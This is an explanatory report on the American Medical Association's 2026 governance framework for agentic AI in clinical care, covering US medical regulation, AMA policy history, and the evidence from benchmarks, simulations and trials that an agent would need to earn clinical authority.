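# The American Medical Association's Governance Framework for Agentic AI in Clinical Care

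## AI agents in medicine and who governs medical practice in the United States

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of physicians in the United States, published a governance framework in October 2026 for AI agents that take on clinical work. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework requires evidence before an agent is given clinical authority, and that it includes four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensing. Clinical authority means permission to perform a clinical function, which is any task that is part of a patient's care, such as diagnosing, prescribing or monitoring.

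The AMA has no power to grant that permission. Several public and private bodies share authority over American medical practice, and they designed their rules for clinicians and the products clinicians use. An AI agent is a product that does some of a clinician's work.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps, taking actions itself without a person directing each step. If a patient needs a blood thinner, an advisory tool suggests a dose, which a physician reviews and changes if necessary before writing the order. An agent looks up the patient's kidney function and other medicines in the record, picks a dose, sends the order to the pharmacy and books the follow-up blood test. The same model could make the same mistake in either role, but a physician must approve the advisory tool's dose before it is ordered, while the pharmacy may fill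 the agent's order before any clinician knows about it. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a similar risk, that an inaccurate or biased decision could do significant harm before a clinician can step in.

Most real systems fall between these two. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for leaders of academic medical centers, arranges them by autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without a person approving each action. The ambient scribe is the least autonomous and drafts a visit note for the clinician to check. An inbox tool has more autonomy when it both drafts replies to patients' messages and routes the messages to staff. A prior authorization agent files requests for an insurer's approval of a treatment, and people review only the exceptions. The most autonomous software edits the medication list in the patient's record.

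Risk does not rise steadily from clerical to clinical tasks. Prior authorization sounds clerical, but the agent has to interpret clinical data, match it to the insurer's criteria and file on the hospital's behalf without a clinician reading that patient's case. If the agent makes a mistake, the error is already in another organization's system by the time anyone looks. The guide therefore treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the key safety variable.

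Agents of this kind were already at work in US hospitals by April 2026, when the guide came out. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, has a feature that can search clinical data on its own and fill in sets of orders in advance. Prior authorization agents submit requests without anyone triggering them, and some inbox tools send replies to patients. The guide attributes much of the demand for prior authorization agents to a federal rule that gives insurers 72 hours to answer an urgent request and seven days to answer a standard one. (Those deadlines fall on the insurers, so the pressure on hospitals to file faster is indirect.)

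The number of organizations that use agents is harder to measure, because people use the word loosely. In a survey by the trade publication HealthLeaders, 27% of organizations said they already used agentic AI. But HealthLeaders lists four main areas of development for it: note creation and transcription, data mining, clinical decision support, and patient-facing tasks such as scheduling. Under the definition above, a scribe that only drafts a note is not an agent, and neither is decision support that leaves the decision to the physician. The 27% figure therefore probably overstates how many organizations use agents in that sense.

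### How many physicians use AI

The AMA has much better data on AI of all kinds. In a press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, the AMA (2026) announced that 81% of physicians "use AI in their practices", more than double the 38% of 2023, but the survey itself supports a narrower claim.

The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) collected responses from 1,692 US physicians between January 15 and February 2, 2026. Of the 1,342 who answered a question about which of 17 named AI applications they currently incorporated into their practice, 72% picked at least one, 9% were uncertain which AI applications their practice offered, and 19% reported no use. The AMA combines the first two groups to report 81% "awareness or use".

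In the 2026 survey, 72% of physicians named an AI application they use, nearly double the 38% in 2023. The comparison is rough because the 2023 survey had no "uncertain" option, the list of applications has since grown from 15 to 17, and the 2026 results include some partly completed questionnaires, unlike those of earlier years. The AMA acknowledges that changes to the questionnaire limit strict comparison between years. These changes are unlikely to explain most of the growth, however, because the 2024 survey already offered the "uncertain" option and only 48% named a use then.

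The survey also shows what physicians use AI for:

| Application | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
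| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

As the survey words it, each of these produces text or a suggestion for a person to read. Physicians' heavy use of AI in 2026 is therefore mostly use of advisory tools, and neither the 81% nor the 72% is evidence that agents have become routine. Physicians do expect some movement toward delegation. Among those who considered automated insurance pre-authorization relevant to their work, 43% expected to have it in their practice by the end of 2026.

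The AMA asked the same physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks had the highest average ranking, and 31% of the physicians ranked them first. Monitoring products after they reach the market came next.

### Who governs medical practice

**State boards license people.** Each state has a law that defines the practice of medicine and prohibits practicing without a license. A medical board checks an applicant's degree, training and examination results before granting a license, and it can later investigate the physician and suspend or revoke the license. Nurses and pharmacists have their own boards. A physician's license is not limited to a specialty, so the law relies on professional judgment, and on the other authorities below, to keep a dermatologist from attempting heart surgery.

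The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, regulates medical devices, including some software, that are meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Before selling many of these devices, the manufacturer must satisfy the FDA with evidence suited to the device's intended use. The FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, so a physician may generally use a lawfully marketed device for a purpose the manufacturer never listed.

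**Courts decide negligence claims.** A patient who is harmed can sue, usually in a state court, and the court decides whether the clinician fell below the standard of care, which is the care a reasonably competent clinician would give. Courts act only after harm has happened and someone has brought a case. Their judgments are against people and organizations, which can pay damages.

**Hospitals decide who may do what on their premises.** Even a licensed surgeon needs a hospital's permission to operate there. Hospitals verify a clinician's qualifications and then grant privileges, which are permissions for particular kinds of work, and they can narrow or withdraw these if the clinician's results are poor. Hospitals also choose and configure the software their staff use. These controls don't cover care outside the hospital, and much American care takes place in small practices or through online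 companies that have no equivalent of a hospital's credentialing committee.

This division works reasonably well for an advisory tool. The FDA may have reviewed the software, and an identifiable physician with a license, a duty to the patient and hospital privileges decides whether to accept its suggestion.

If the blood-thinner agent orders twice the right dose and the patient bleeds, the state board has nobody to discipline for the decision itself, because the agent holds no license. The board could pursue the physician nominally in charge, but only for how she supervised, and she may never have seen the order. The FDA could ask whether the software was safe for its intended use, but that would not settle whether this patient should have had this drug. If the agent changes as it operates, it also no longer matches the product the FDA reviewed. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* notes that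 such a system, if it counts as a medical device, needs either a plan for its changes agreed in advance or a new filing for each one. A court can hear the patient's claim, but it has to find a person or company whose conduct fell short, and the physician, the hospital, and the company that built the agent can each blame another.

The hospital is perhaps best placed to act, because it can switch the agent off. It could also limit the agent to certain tasks, much as it grants privileges to clinicians. Few hospitals seem ready for that. According to the guide, most academic medical centers designed their AI governance for advisory tools. They ask whether a model's output is valid and how to present it to clinicians, but have no settled process for software that starts actions on its own. Many already use inbox tools and prior authorization assistants without having classified them as agents.

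Vaidya describes industry groups writing guidance for AI agents in the absence of federal regulation. Some existing federal rules, including those for devices and for prior authorization, do apply to agents without mentioning them, but groups without legal authority have still had room to propose how the system should work. The AMA is the most prominent of these groups.

### The AMA and the standing of its documents

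The AMA is a private membership association. It had 290,796 members at the end of 2024, about 19% of the country's 1,553,690 physicians and medical students, according to *Demographic Characteristics of the House of Delegates and AMA Leadership* (AMA, 2025). Nearly half of those members (47%) were students or residents (physicians still in specialty training). Among all other physicians, including retired ones, about 12% were members. Membership passed 300,000 in 2025, according to the AMA's *2025 AMA Annual Report*.

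The AMA's claim to speak for the profession therefore rests more on other organizations than on individual members. More than 190 state and specialty medical societies send representatives to its policymaking assembly, the House of Delegates. The House has over 700 voting delegates, according to the AMA's *House of Delegates Reference Manual* (2025). State societies and national specialty societies hold equal numbers of seats, and smaller allotments go to the military and other federal medical services, to students and residents, and to sections for groups such as physicians in private practice. Every delegate must be an AMA member. A physician who never joined may still be represented indirectly through her specialty society, though a society's number of seats depends largely on how many of its members belong to the AMA. Delegates also tend to be later in their careers than AMA members overall,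 and students and residents made up only about 11% of delegates at the end of 2024.

The House meets twice a year, typically in June and November. Committees hear testimony on each proposal and recommend an action, and then the delegates vote. Most business needs only a simple majority. Adopted proposals become official AMA policy, which the Board of Trustees must carry out. If the House has no policy on a subject, the Board infers what position the House would take from the House's related decisions, and that interpretation counts as AMA policy until the next meeting. The Board can depart from existing policy only by a two-thirds vote, and must then bring the matter to the House.

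In June 2026 the House used this process to set policy on AI. *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026) reproduces part of a resolution in which the House told the AMA's leaders to press for laws requiring AI tools to be used "at the direction of the treating physician". The House also ordered a study of how to regulate and license "autonomous and semiautonomous augmented and/or artificial intelligence performing clinical functions". The AMA prefers to read "AI" as "augmented intelligence". According to the law firm Manatt, this phrase stresses that the technology assists people and does not replace them. It fits software that suggests a dose better than software that places the order itself, and the delegates evidently felt they needed both terms.

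The AMA also publishes many documents that its delegates never vote on. Much of its recent work on AI comes from the Center for Digital Health and AI, whose launch Medical Economics (2025) reported on October 20, 2025. The AMA assigned the Center to work with regulators and policymakers, fit AI into clinical workflow, train physicians, and build partnerships with technology companies and others. The Center's publications include the 2026 physician survey and *AI and the Practice of Medicine*, a report on physicians' responsibility and accountability. Such documents can explain House policy or address questions the House has not taken up, but publication by the Center does not make them policy. The framework for agents appeared in October 2026, between the House's regular June and November meetings, so the AMA's name alone does not give it the standing of a resolution.

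Outside the AMA the distinction matters less, because neither kind of document is law. A House resolution commits the Board to lobby, but it imposes no duty on a state board, the FDA, a hospital or the company that built an agent. The framework becomes binding only if someone with authority adopts it, such as a legislature that copies its terms into a statute or a hospital that writes them into its own rules. A lawyer might also offer it in court as evidence of what careful practice requires, though the court could give it little weight.

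## What the AMA framework says and how it came about

The AMA published its "Governance framework for agentic AI assuming clinical functions" by October 13, 2026, when Bruce reported on it. "Assuming" here means taking over, so the title points to agents that perform a clinical function themselves, such as choosing and ordering a drug, rather than software that helps a physician do so. Vaidya lists ambient documentation, diagnostics and patient monitoring among the areas of care where these tools are spreading. An ambient documentation tool fits the title only if it does more than draft a note, for instance by submitting the orders the physician mentioned during the visit.

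The framework seems to have two audiences. Vaidya presents it as a guide to the AMA's own approach to agents, which in practice means the positions it takes with legislators and regulators. Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, refers to recent AMA guidance on how organizations use and govern clinical AI, which is probably the same document. A lobbyist could use the four questions to judge a bill, and a hospital committee could ask a vendor the same questions before switching an agent on.

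### The principle

The AMA demands evidence and, according to Vaidya's summary, also requires an agent to maintain high-quality performance once it performs a clinical function.

The demand for evidence puts the burden of proof on the company or hospital that wants to use an agent. If it wants an agent to order blood thinners, for example, it has to show that the agent orders them well. A physician who objects doesn't have to prove that the agent is dangerous. State boards put the same burden on new physicians. Hospitals have not always required as much evidence for agents, some of which they never classified as agents.

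The second condition makes the permission provisional, which is more than states ask of physicians. A physician renews her license mostly by paying a fee and completing continuing education, and her board rarely looks at her results unless someone complains. With an agent, somebody has to keep measuring whether it still performs well, and it could lose its permission before it has harmed anyone. The stricter treatment is reasonable because a software update can change an agent overnight, and because an agent repeats its mistakes. If it misreads kidney function, it does so for every similar patient in every hospital that has installed it.

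The AMA had been asking for evidence for years. Since 2019 its House of Delegates has wanted insurers to pay for clinical AI only if it has clinical validation and high-quality evidence. Since 2024 it has also wanted developers to tell buyers how outside parties check a model's performance over time, including any drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or medical practice change). Good evidence gets a product bought or paid for under those policies, but the framework offers a much larger reward by permitting the agent to act.

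### The four questions

Vaidya summarizes the four questions without quoting them. They cover which tasks agents should be allowed to perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what the agents do.

House policy suggests what answers the AMA would want, because the AMA's Board must carry it out. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprinted the main policies on AI together with a proposal to the AMA's section for physicians in private practice. The policies predate the framework, so they are only a guide to the likely answers.

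The 2024 policy mostly leaves decisions about which tasks AI may perform to the medical specialties. It names specialty societies, clinical experts and informaticists (specialists in health data) as best placed to identify suitable uses of AI in their own fields and to set standards for them. Cardiologists, for instance, would have a large say in whether an agent may adjust blood thinners. In every field, the policy prohibits AI tools from producing records, messages or other content on a physician's behalf without the physician's consent and final review. An inbox tool that answers patients before a physician has read the reply breaks that rule.

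The list of permitted tasks matters most for licensing. Booking a blood test raises no licensing problem, but when an agent chooses a dose, somebody has to decide whether it is a licensed physician's tool or is practicing medicine itself.

House policy calls for more scrutiny of systems that could do more harm, with physicians applying their own judgment earlier in the patient's care as the potential harm rises. An agent that sends flu vaccine reminders could therefore run with occasional checks by a physician, while one that handles blood thinners would need a physician's judgment before the order is placed. Under the policy, practices and institutions also should not use AI whose risks they cannot mitigate, so whether an agent is acceptable depends partly on who deploys it. The same agent might be acceptable in a large hospital, where pharmacists on duty all night can catch a wrong dose,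 but not in a two-physician practice that would miss the error.

Developers should also disclose the population and setting they intend a product for, and their evidence from experts who validated it there. Good results among hospital inpatients, who have frequent blood tests, are little evidence that an agent will work for outpatients whose last kidney test is a year old. These disclosures bear on both liability and licensing, because a court could ask whether a hospital used the agent outside the conditions in which it had worked, and a regulator could write those conditions into any permission it grants.

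Since 2019 the AMA's House of Delegates has held that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm. For an autonomous system that screens, diagnoses or treats patients, it considers that to be the developer when the harm comes directly from a system failure or a misdiagnosis, and it expects the developer to carry insurance. If a hospital forces its physicians to use a system and so prevents them from reducing the risk, the House holds that the hospital should bear all the liability. It also holds that physicians should not be liable for a product's performance if they had no reason to know of problems with its quality or safety. All three rules protect physicians, whom the AMA represents, and developers and hospitals have obvious reasons to dispute them.

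Accountability covers more than who pays for injuries. The second half of the AMA's principle can work only if someone receives the agent's performance figures and has the power to stop the agent before anything goes wrong. A contract that makes the developer pay for injuries does not by itself give anyone that job.

### AMA policy from 2018 to 2024

The House adopted its first policy on AI in 2018 and a second in 2019, and it reaffirmed both in 2025. The 2018 policy is largely about good design and calls for AI that is transparent, clinically valid and reproducible, and for developers to address bias. The 2019 policy covers payment and liability and is the source of the rule on developers of autonomous systems. That rule settles who insures these systems, which suggests that the AMA had not ruled them out entirely.

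Both policies date from when medical AI mostly meant devices built for a single job. In a later report to the House, the AMA's Board said that AI had since expanded to include large language models and other generative AI, and that the old policies were no longer enough. As a first step, the Board had approved principles in November 2023 to guide the AMA's lobbying. They were drafted by the Council on Legislation, an AMA body that works on proposed laws. The AMA announced them as the cornerstone of its advocacy on AI and as support for national governance policies. The House adopted an expanded version as policy in 2024.

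That policy calls for national rules on AI in health care and states that voluntary compliance by industry "is not sufficient". By that standard, the October framework can only be a stopgap because it is voluntary.

The 2024 policy at first appears strict about supervision. It requires specified points at which a "qualified human" intervenes in clinical decisions influenced by AI, and it defines that person as a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI. A nurse supervising a prescribing agent would not qualify, nor would a dermatologist supervising an agent that manages heart failure.

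But the central sentence is loosely worded. It says there "generally should be" a qualified human in the loop for medical decisions, "with few exceptions", but doesn't list the exceptions. The human also only has to be capable of intervening or overriding the output, whereas a human in the loop in the stricter sense must review or approve an action before it takes effect. A physician who could cancel the blood-thinner order, but hears of it only after the patient has taken the first pill, arguably satisfies the wording. The AMA would presumably say that such an arrangement lacks a real intervention point, and the rest of the clause would support that reading. Still, by 2024 the House had left some room for AI that acts before a physician has approved the action.

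### The June 2026 policies

In the spring of 2026, some AMA members wanted to remove that leeway. Tyroch's proposal, which the private practice section received in March, cited three developments as grounds for action. One was the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress that would let FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs. Another was a pilot in Utah that allowed the company Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions independently. The third was a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group in Austin, Texas, that would create an autonomous AI provider.

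Tyroch asked the AMA to draft two model laws. The first would declare that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing or in managing care. The second would prohibit the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers". The Federation is an odd target because it is an association of the state boards and issues no medical licenses. A state legislature could license an AI system without the Federation's help.

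According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, the association had adopted a policy against AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing, or as a "care management substitute for a physician", which is close to Tyroch's wording. The association then asked the Texas delegates to bring a resolution to the AMA, and it credits that request with leading to the national policy.

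The resolution the House adopted in June was milder than either text. According to *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI*, it calls for laws requiring AI tools to work at the treating physician's direction and within a physician-led team, respect continuity of care, follow the relevant rules on liability and documentation, and have "transparent, auditable data demonstrating safety and efficacy". In the resolution, the AMA also affirms that the practice of medicine must remain under physician oversight. Tyroch wanted a law against independent licenses for AI, but the House asked only for a study.

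Whether an AI agent can comply depends on what "at the direction of the treating physician" means, which the quoted text does not specify. It could mean that the physician directs each action, in which case nothing that counts as an AI agent could comply. It could also mean that she gives general instructions and the agent carries them out, much as a nurse under a standing order vaccinates everyone who meets set criteria without asking a physician about each patient. The blood-thinner agent could comply on that reading, as long as a physician had set its limits and remained responsible for the patient.

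The AMA's press release about the meeting was closer to the stricter reading. In it, the AMA said the new policies establish that AI should be an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker", with physician oversight whenever AI is used in patient care.

The delegates also adopted a policy on clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that the AMA will work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for how these tools attribute, evaluate and validate evidence. The AMA wants physicians to see enough information to judge a recommendation, and its *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* gives the grading of the medical evidence and its sources as examples.

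Much of this concerns a different kind of evidence from the framework's. A decision support tool may cite a good trial of a blood thinner, which is evidence about the drug. Giving an agent clinical authority requires evidence about the agent itself, such as how often it picks the right dose and what happens to the patients. An agent could cite good trials and still overlook a patient's kidney results. The June policy touches on this second kind of evidence when it calls for validation, and the resolution does so more directly by demanding data on safety and efficacy.

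Insurers were the other subject of the June meeting, where the delegates wanted physicians to review coverage decisions that involve AI. According to the Texas Medical Association's article, a Texas law, SB 815, already requires a trained and qualified human reviewer to make any finding that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental, and lets the state's insurance department audit insurers' use of AI. Physicians have a direct interest because a refusal from an insurer's software can block treatment they have recommended. The House's distrust of autonomous AI in June was thus partly distrust of how insurers use it.

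### The August statement on physicians' responsibilities

Two months later the AMA published a statement on the role of physicians when software can do more of their work. The press also called this document a framework, so it is easy to confuse with the one on agents. The AMA produced it with the Digital Medicine Society, whose own account, *Defining the Physician’s Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, describes the society's part as support for the AMA.

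The two organizations had held a meeting of experts to prepare for the framework. According to a background report by the Digital Medicine Society, the aim was to agree on a clear and authoritative account of the physician's role, based on evidence and practical experience. The society's agenda for an AMA event also includes a session on the payment, licensure and governance policies that would let AI into clinical care while keeping physicians accountable. So the organizers were already linking the physician's role to the rules for AI before the framework came out.

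The AMA's statement lists five enduring responsibilities for physicians: to preserve trust through human connection, use and promote clinical judgment, lead changes in medical practice, oversee the responsible use of technology, and advance the profession. The list comes with a roadmap, which Medical Economics' *What physicians need to know about the AMA's new AI framework* (2026) describes as extending to other groups in health care, including other clinical professionals and patients.

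The headings name no medical tasks such as diagnosing, prescribing or monitoring, although clinical judgment comes close to diagnosing. The omission seems deliberate, since Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes the document as saying that "individual tasks will evolve as technology advances". Tyroch had tried to protect the physician's role by reserving tasks for physicians. In August the AMA instead defined the role by responsibilities, which a physician can keep while an agent takes over some of the tasks. An agent that prescribes would take over part of the physician's role if that role included prescribing, but if the role is to oversee technology responsibly, the agent is another technology for the physician to oversee.

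That makes the statement more flexible but weaker as a limit. Axios reports that the AMA still insisted that humans must stay in the loop and that AI cannot replace them. But a hospital could assign most routine prescribing to an agent, keep one physician in charge of a thousand patients, and plausibly claim that she was overseeing the technology. To object, the AMA would need a standard for how much an agent may do and how closely a physician must watch it, which it tries to supply with the four questions.

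### How far the framework accepts autonomy

The framework allows an agent to earn clinical authority, so the AMA now accepts in principle that software may perform clinical functions. This fits poorly with its press release from June, four months earlier, in which the AMA said AI should never be an autonomous decision-maker. The new position is even further from Tyroch's proposal, which would have barred AI from replacing physicians in prescribing, regardless of the evidence.

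The change is smaller when compared with the House's older policies. The 2019 policy had already assigned liability for autonomous systems that diagnose and treat, and the 2024 policy had allowed exceptions to keeping a human in the loop. But those policies gave no way to tell which systems deserved an exception. The framework bases that decision on evidence and requires that the systems keep performing well. Vaidya presents the framework as part of the AMA's continued insistence that physicians have a central role in developing and deploying the technology, which does little to suggest that the AMA has changed sides.

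The framework and the June resolution are compatible if a physician directs the agent in general terms and the evidence determines how much she can leave to it. They would conflict if enough evidence could entitle an agent to treat patients without a physician's direction. The framework covers much the same subject as the study the House ordered in June, but it lacks the standing of a resolution, so the resolution should prevail inside the AMA if the two conflict. The most reasonable reading is therefore that clinical authority means permission to work under a physician's direction with less checking of each step.

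### Reception and follow-up

The trade press covered the framework within days. Bruce reported on it on October 13, Vaidya on October 15, and Gleeson (2026), in *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*, on October 16. Bruce's headline led with the demand for evidence, while Vaidya began with the questions of what an agent may do and who is responsible for it. These news reports don't show what hospitals, developers or state boards thought of the framework.

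The AMA soon went further on the issues these questions raise. In October it also directed proposals on generative AI at the FDA, which it summarized as a call for oversight in proportion to risk. On October 29 it issued a separate framework on liability, which it presented as a call for clear accountability. Muoio reports that the framework sets out how different parties should share responsibility for clinical AI's decisions, actions and failures.

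Southwick (2026), in *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference*, reports that John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said AI will not replace doctors, but that doctors will have to accept that they need to use it. He was speaking about AI in general, not about the framework.

In November a new AMA policy addressed licensing, and the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI* rules out licensing AI as a physician. If the AMA gets its way, an agent may earn clinical authority, but not in the form of a physician's license.

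## What evidence an agent would need to earn clinical authority

The blood-thinner agent might calculate the wrong dose, overlook a recent bleed noted in the record, or order the right dose twice. It might also work well at first and then get worse after an update. No single study would catch all of these failures, so a company seeking clinical authority for its agent needs several kinds of evidence. Researchers usually start with tests that put no patient at risk and move on to real patients only if the results are good.

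The evidence also has to match the action the agent would take. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose judging each pairing of a task with an action in its workflow, not the product as a whole. On that view, a record of good dose suggestions would not entitle the same software to place orders. Clinicians may have quietly corrected some of the bad suggestions, a safeguard that would be missing if the software placed orders itself.

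### Exams and simulated patients

The easiest test to run is an exam-style benchmark, a set of written questions with known answers. It can eliminate weak systems quickly and help developers choose between designs. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes how Goodell and colleagues tested agents on clinical calculations. Purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents and from 88% to 16% for Llama-based agents. Estimating kidney function is also a clinical calculation, so a hospital should ask whether the blood-thinner agent uses a calculator or relies on the language model to do the arithmetic.

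An exam question supplies the relevant facts and asks for one answer, but in a real record those facts may be missing or buried among thousands of others, and the agent has to work out what is missing and when to call a physician. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 had already passed the US medical licensing exam when Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) tested it on 20 detailed cancer cases in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*. Working alone, it produced only 30.3% of the points that experts expected in the treatment plans, partly because it had no specialized tools for analyzing scans and tissue slides.

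The researchers then built an agent by giving GPT-4 those tools, along with a calculator, web search, a database of cancer mutations and about 6,800 medical documents. For each simulated patient the agent chose its own tools, often using the output of one as the input for the next. In one case it outlined a tumor on two scans taken at different times and calculated that the tumor had grown by a factor of 2.14. In a blinded evaluation, four experts found that the agent's plans now covered 87.2% of the expected points. The agent used 56 of the 64 tools the cases required.

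The study's abstract reports correct conclusions in 91.0% of cases, but that figure is the share of paragraphs graded correct, not the share of patients. Of 245 paragraphs, 223 were correct, 16 were wrong and six were harmful. For an agent that acts, the rate per patient is what matters. The six harmful paragraphs could all concern one patient or six different ones, so between 5% and 30% of the simulated patients received harmful advice.

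*Precision oncology*, a review from May 2026, calls this study the only direct evidence for a truly autonomous agent in cancer care. The study used twenty gastrointestinal oncology cases, which is a small sample for judging such an agent.

Unlike studies of real patients, simulations let researchers include as many rare emergencies as they like. Researchers can also repeat a case to see whether the system behaves consistently. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes four runs of a product called Doctorina on the same 150 cases, with a simulator answering its questions. The four runs still cover only 150 different cases, so if none of them includes a hidden bleeding disorder, the results won't show how the system handles one.

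### Comparison with past decisions

Researchers can also run a system on real patients' records and compare its choices with the clinicians' decisions. *Assessing the accuracy of the GPT-4 model in multidisciplinary tumor board decision* did this for 610 cancer patients whose treatment a tumor board (a meeting of specialists) had already decided. GPT-4's recommendation fully matched the board's in 67.5% of cases.

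The other third is hard to interpret, because a mismatch doesn't show who was right. The records show how patients did on the treatment they received, but not how they would have done on GPT-4's choice. Scoring by agreement also rewards a system for copying the board's mistakes and penalizes it for improving on the board's decisions. Agreement is also easy when the next step is obvious. It was highest for patients whose disease status was unknown, for whom GPT-4 and the board both mostly recommended a biopsy and scans.

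A hospital can get somewhat better evidence by running an agent silently on current patients. The agent reads the live record and prepares its orders, but the software blocks them, and a pharmacist later compares them with the real ones. This would expose practical faults, such as laboratory results that arrive late, but it can't show how the blocked orders would have affected patients.

### A study with real patients

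*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE system at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. AMIE interviewed 100 adults by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment, then told them which diagnoses they might discuss at the visit. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the conversation could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked.

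No physician stopped a chat, but on three occasions the physician added something: a question to rule out an emergency, advice on when to seek emergency care, and a correction after AMIE described a patient's past surgery as upcoming. The first two additions suggest that supervision contributed to patients' care even without any stops.

Eight weeks later, three internists used chart reviews to establish final diagnoses for the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. A list that usually contains the right diagnosis helps a clinician prepare for a visit, but an agent that starts treatment has to choose one. The 56% is therefore closer to the relevant figure, although AMIE had no examination findings or new test results.

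AMIE also wrote a treatment plan for each patient, which the researchers kept from both patients and clinicians. Blinded physicians found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between these plans and the clinicians' own, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had been sent AMIE's transcript and many had read it, so this was not strictly a comparison between AI and unaided clinicians.

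The patients were also easier cases than average. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and participants had to know English and have access to a computer. About half of the participants were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits.

### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare harm

A hundred chats without a stop sounds reassuring, but a short run of good results is weak evidence about rare events. Suppose each case carries the same chance of harm, *p*. The chance that *n* independent cases all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

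(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Cases without harm | Harm rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | above 14% |
| 50 | above 5.8% |
| 100 | above 3.0% |
| 250 | above 1.2% |
| 1,000 | above 0.3% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% |

The AMIE result is therefore compatible with a physician needing to stop up to 3% of chats. Even that figure is optimistic, because the researchers switched to a faster underlying model after 50 encounters. Each version had about 50 chats with no stops, which rules out only stop rates above roughly 6%.

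If a hospital checks the blood-thinner agent's first 250 orders and finds no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1.2%. At 10,000 orders a year, that would mean 120 injured patients. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 cases without harm, or about 4,700 cases in total if one patient is harmed. These rates are upper limits, and the agent may be much safer.

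The formula also assumes that future patients resemble those in the test and that someone would notice any harm. A bleed can occur weeks after the order, so a case counts as harm-free only after adequate follow-up. Patients with severe kidney disease are among the most likely to bleed, but if only 60 of the 3,000 patients had it, the test rules out only harm rates above about 5% for that group.

### Randomized trials

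An error-free record can't show whether patients would have done better without the agent. To test that, researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without it, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran such a trial at two hospitals in western China. Their chatbot, PreA, took patients' histories, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist. The analysis covered 2,069 participants in three groups of almost equal size: one used PreA alone, one used it with help from staff, and one didn't use it. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for those who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those without it, a 28.7% reduction. Patients found communication easier, and specialists rated the reports far more useful than the ones they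 got for the control group. (Those control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so they were easy to beat.)

Patients did equally well with and without staff help, which confirms that they can use the PreA chatbot without an assistant. The researchers also take this as confirmation that PreA can operate autonomously, but all the patients went on to consult a specialist, so the result doesn't show that they could manage without one. In addition, the main outcomes were time and ratings, and a shorter consultation is good for patients only if it doesn't cause the specialist to miss something.

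Randomized trials can also miss increases in rare harms. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious harm from 1 to 2 in 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial of AI advice to clinicians in Kenya, had 9,691 patients and a failure rate of about 2%, but still couldn't determine whether the advice helped. A trial of the blood-thinner agent would do better to measure something more common, such as how often patients' blood tests stay in the target range, and leave the rarest harms to monitoring.

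None of these studies let the AI order a treatment, so they are not yet evidence for letting an agent prescribe. They do support using such systems to interview patients and prepare for visits, and they give some reason to test the systems further.

### The precedent of diabetic eye screening

Software has been granted autonomy based on trial evidence before. Diabetes can damage the retina, and screening finds the damage while treatment can still save the patient's sight. A system called IDx-DR analyzes photographs of the retina and decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist, without a clinician reading the images.

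In 2018, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the pivotal trial of IDx-DR, an autonomous AI system that detects diabetic retinopathy. Staff at ten primary care sites used the system on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease, and an independent reading center assessed the same people with more thorough imaging. Among the 819 with complete results, the system detected 87.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest. The researchers had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

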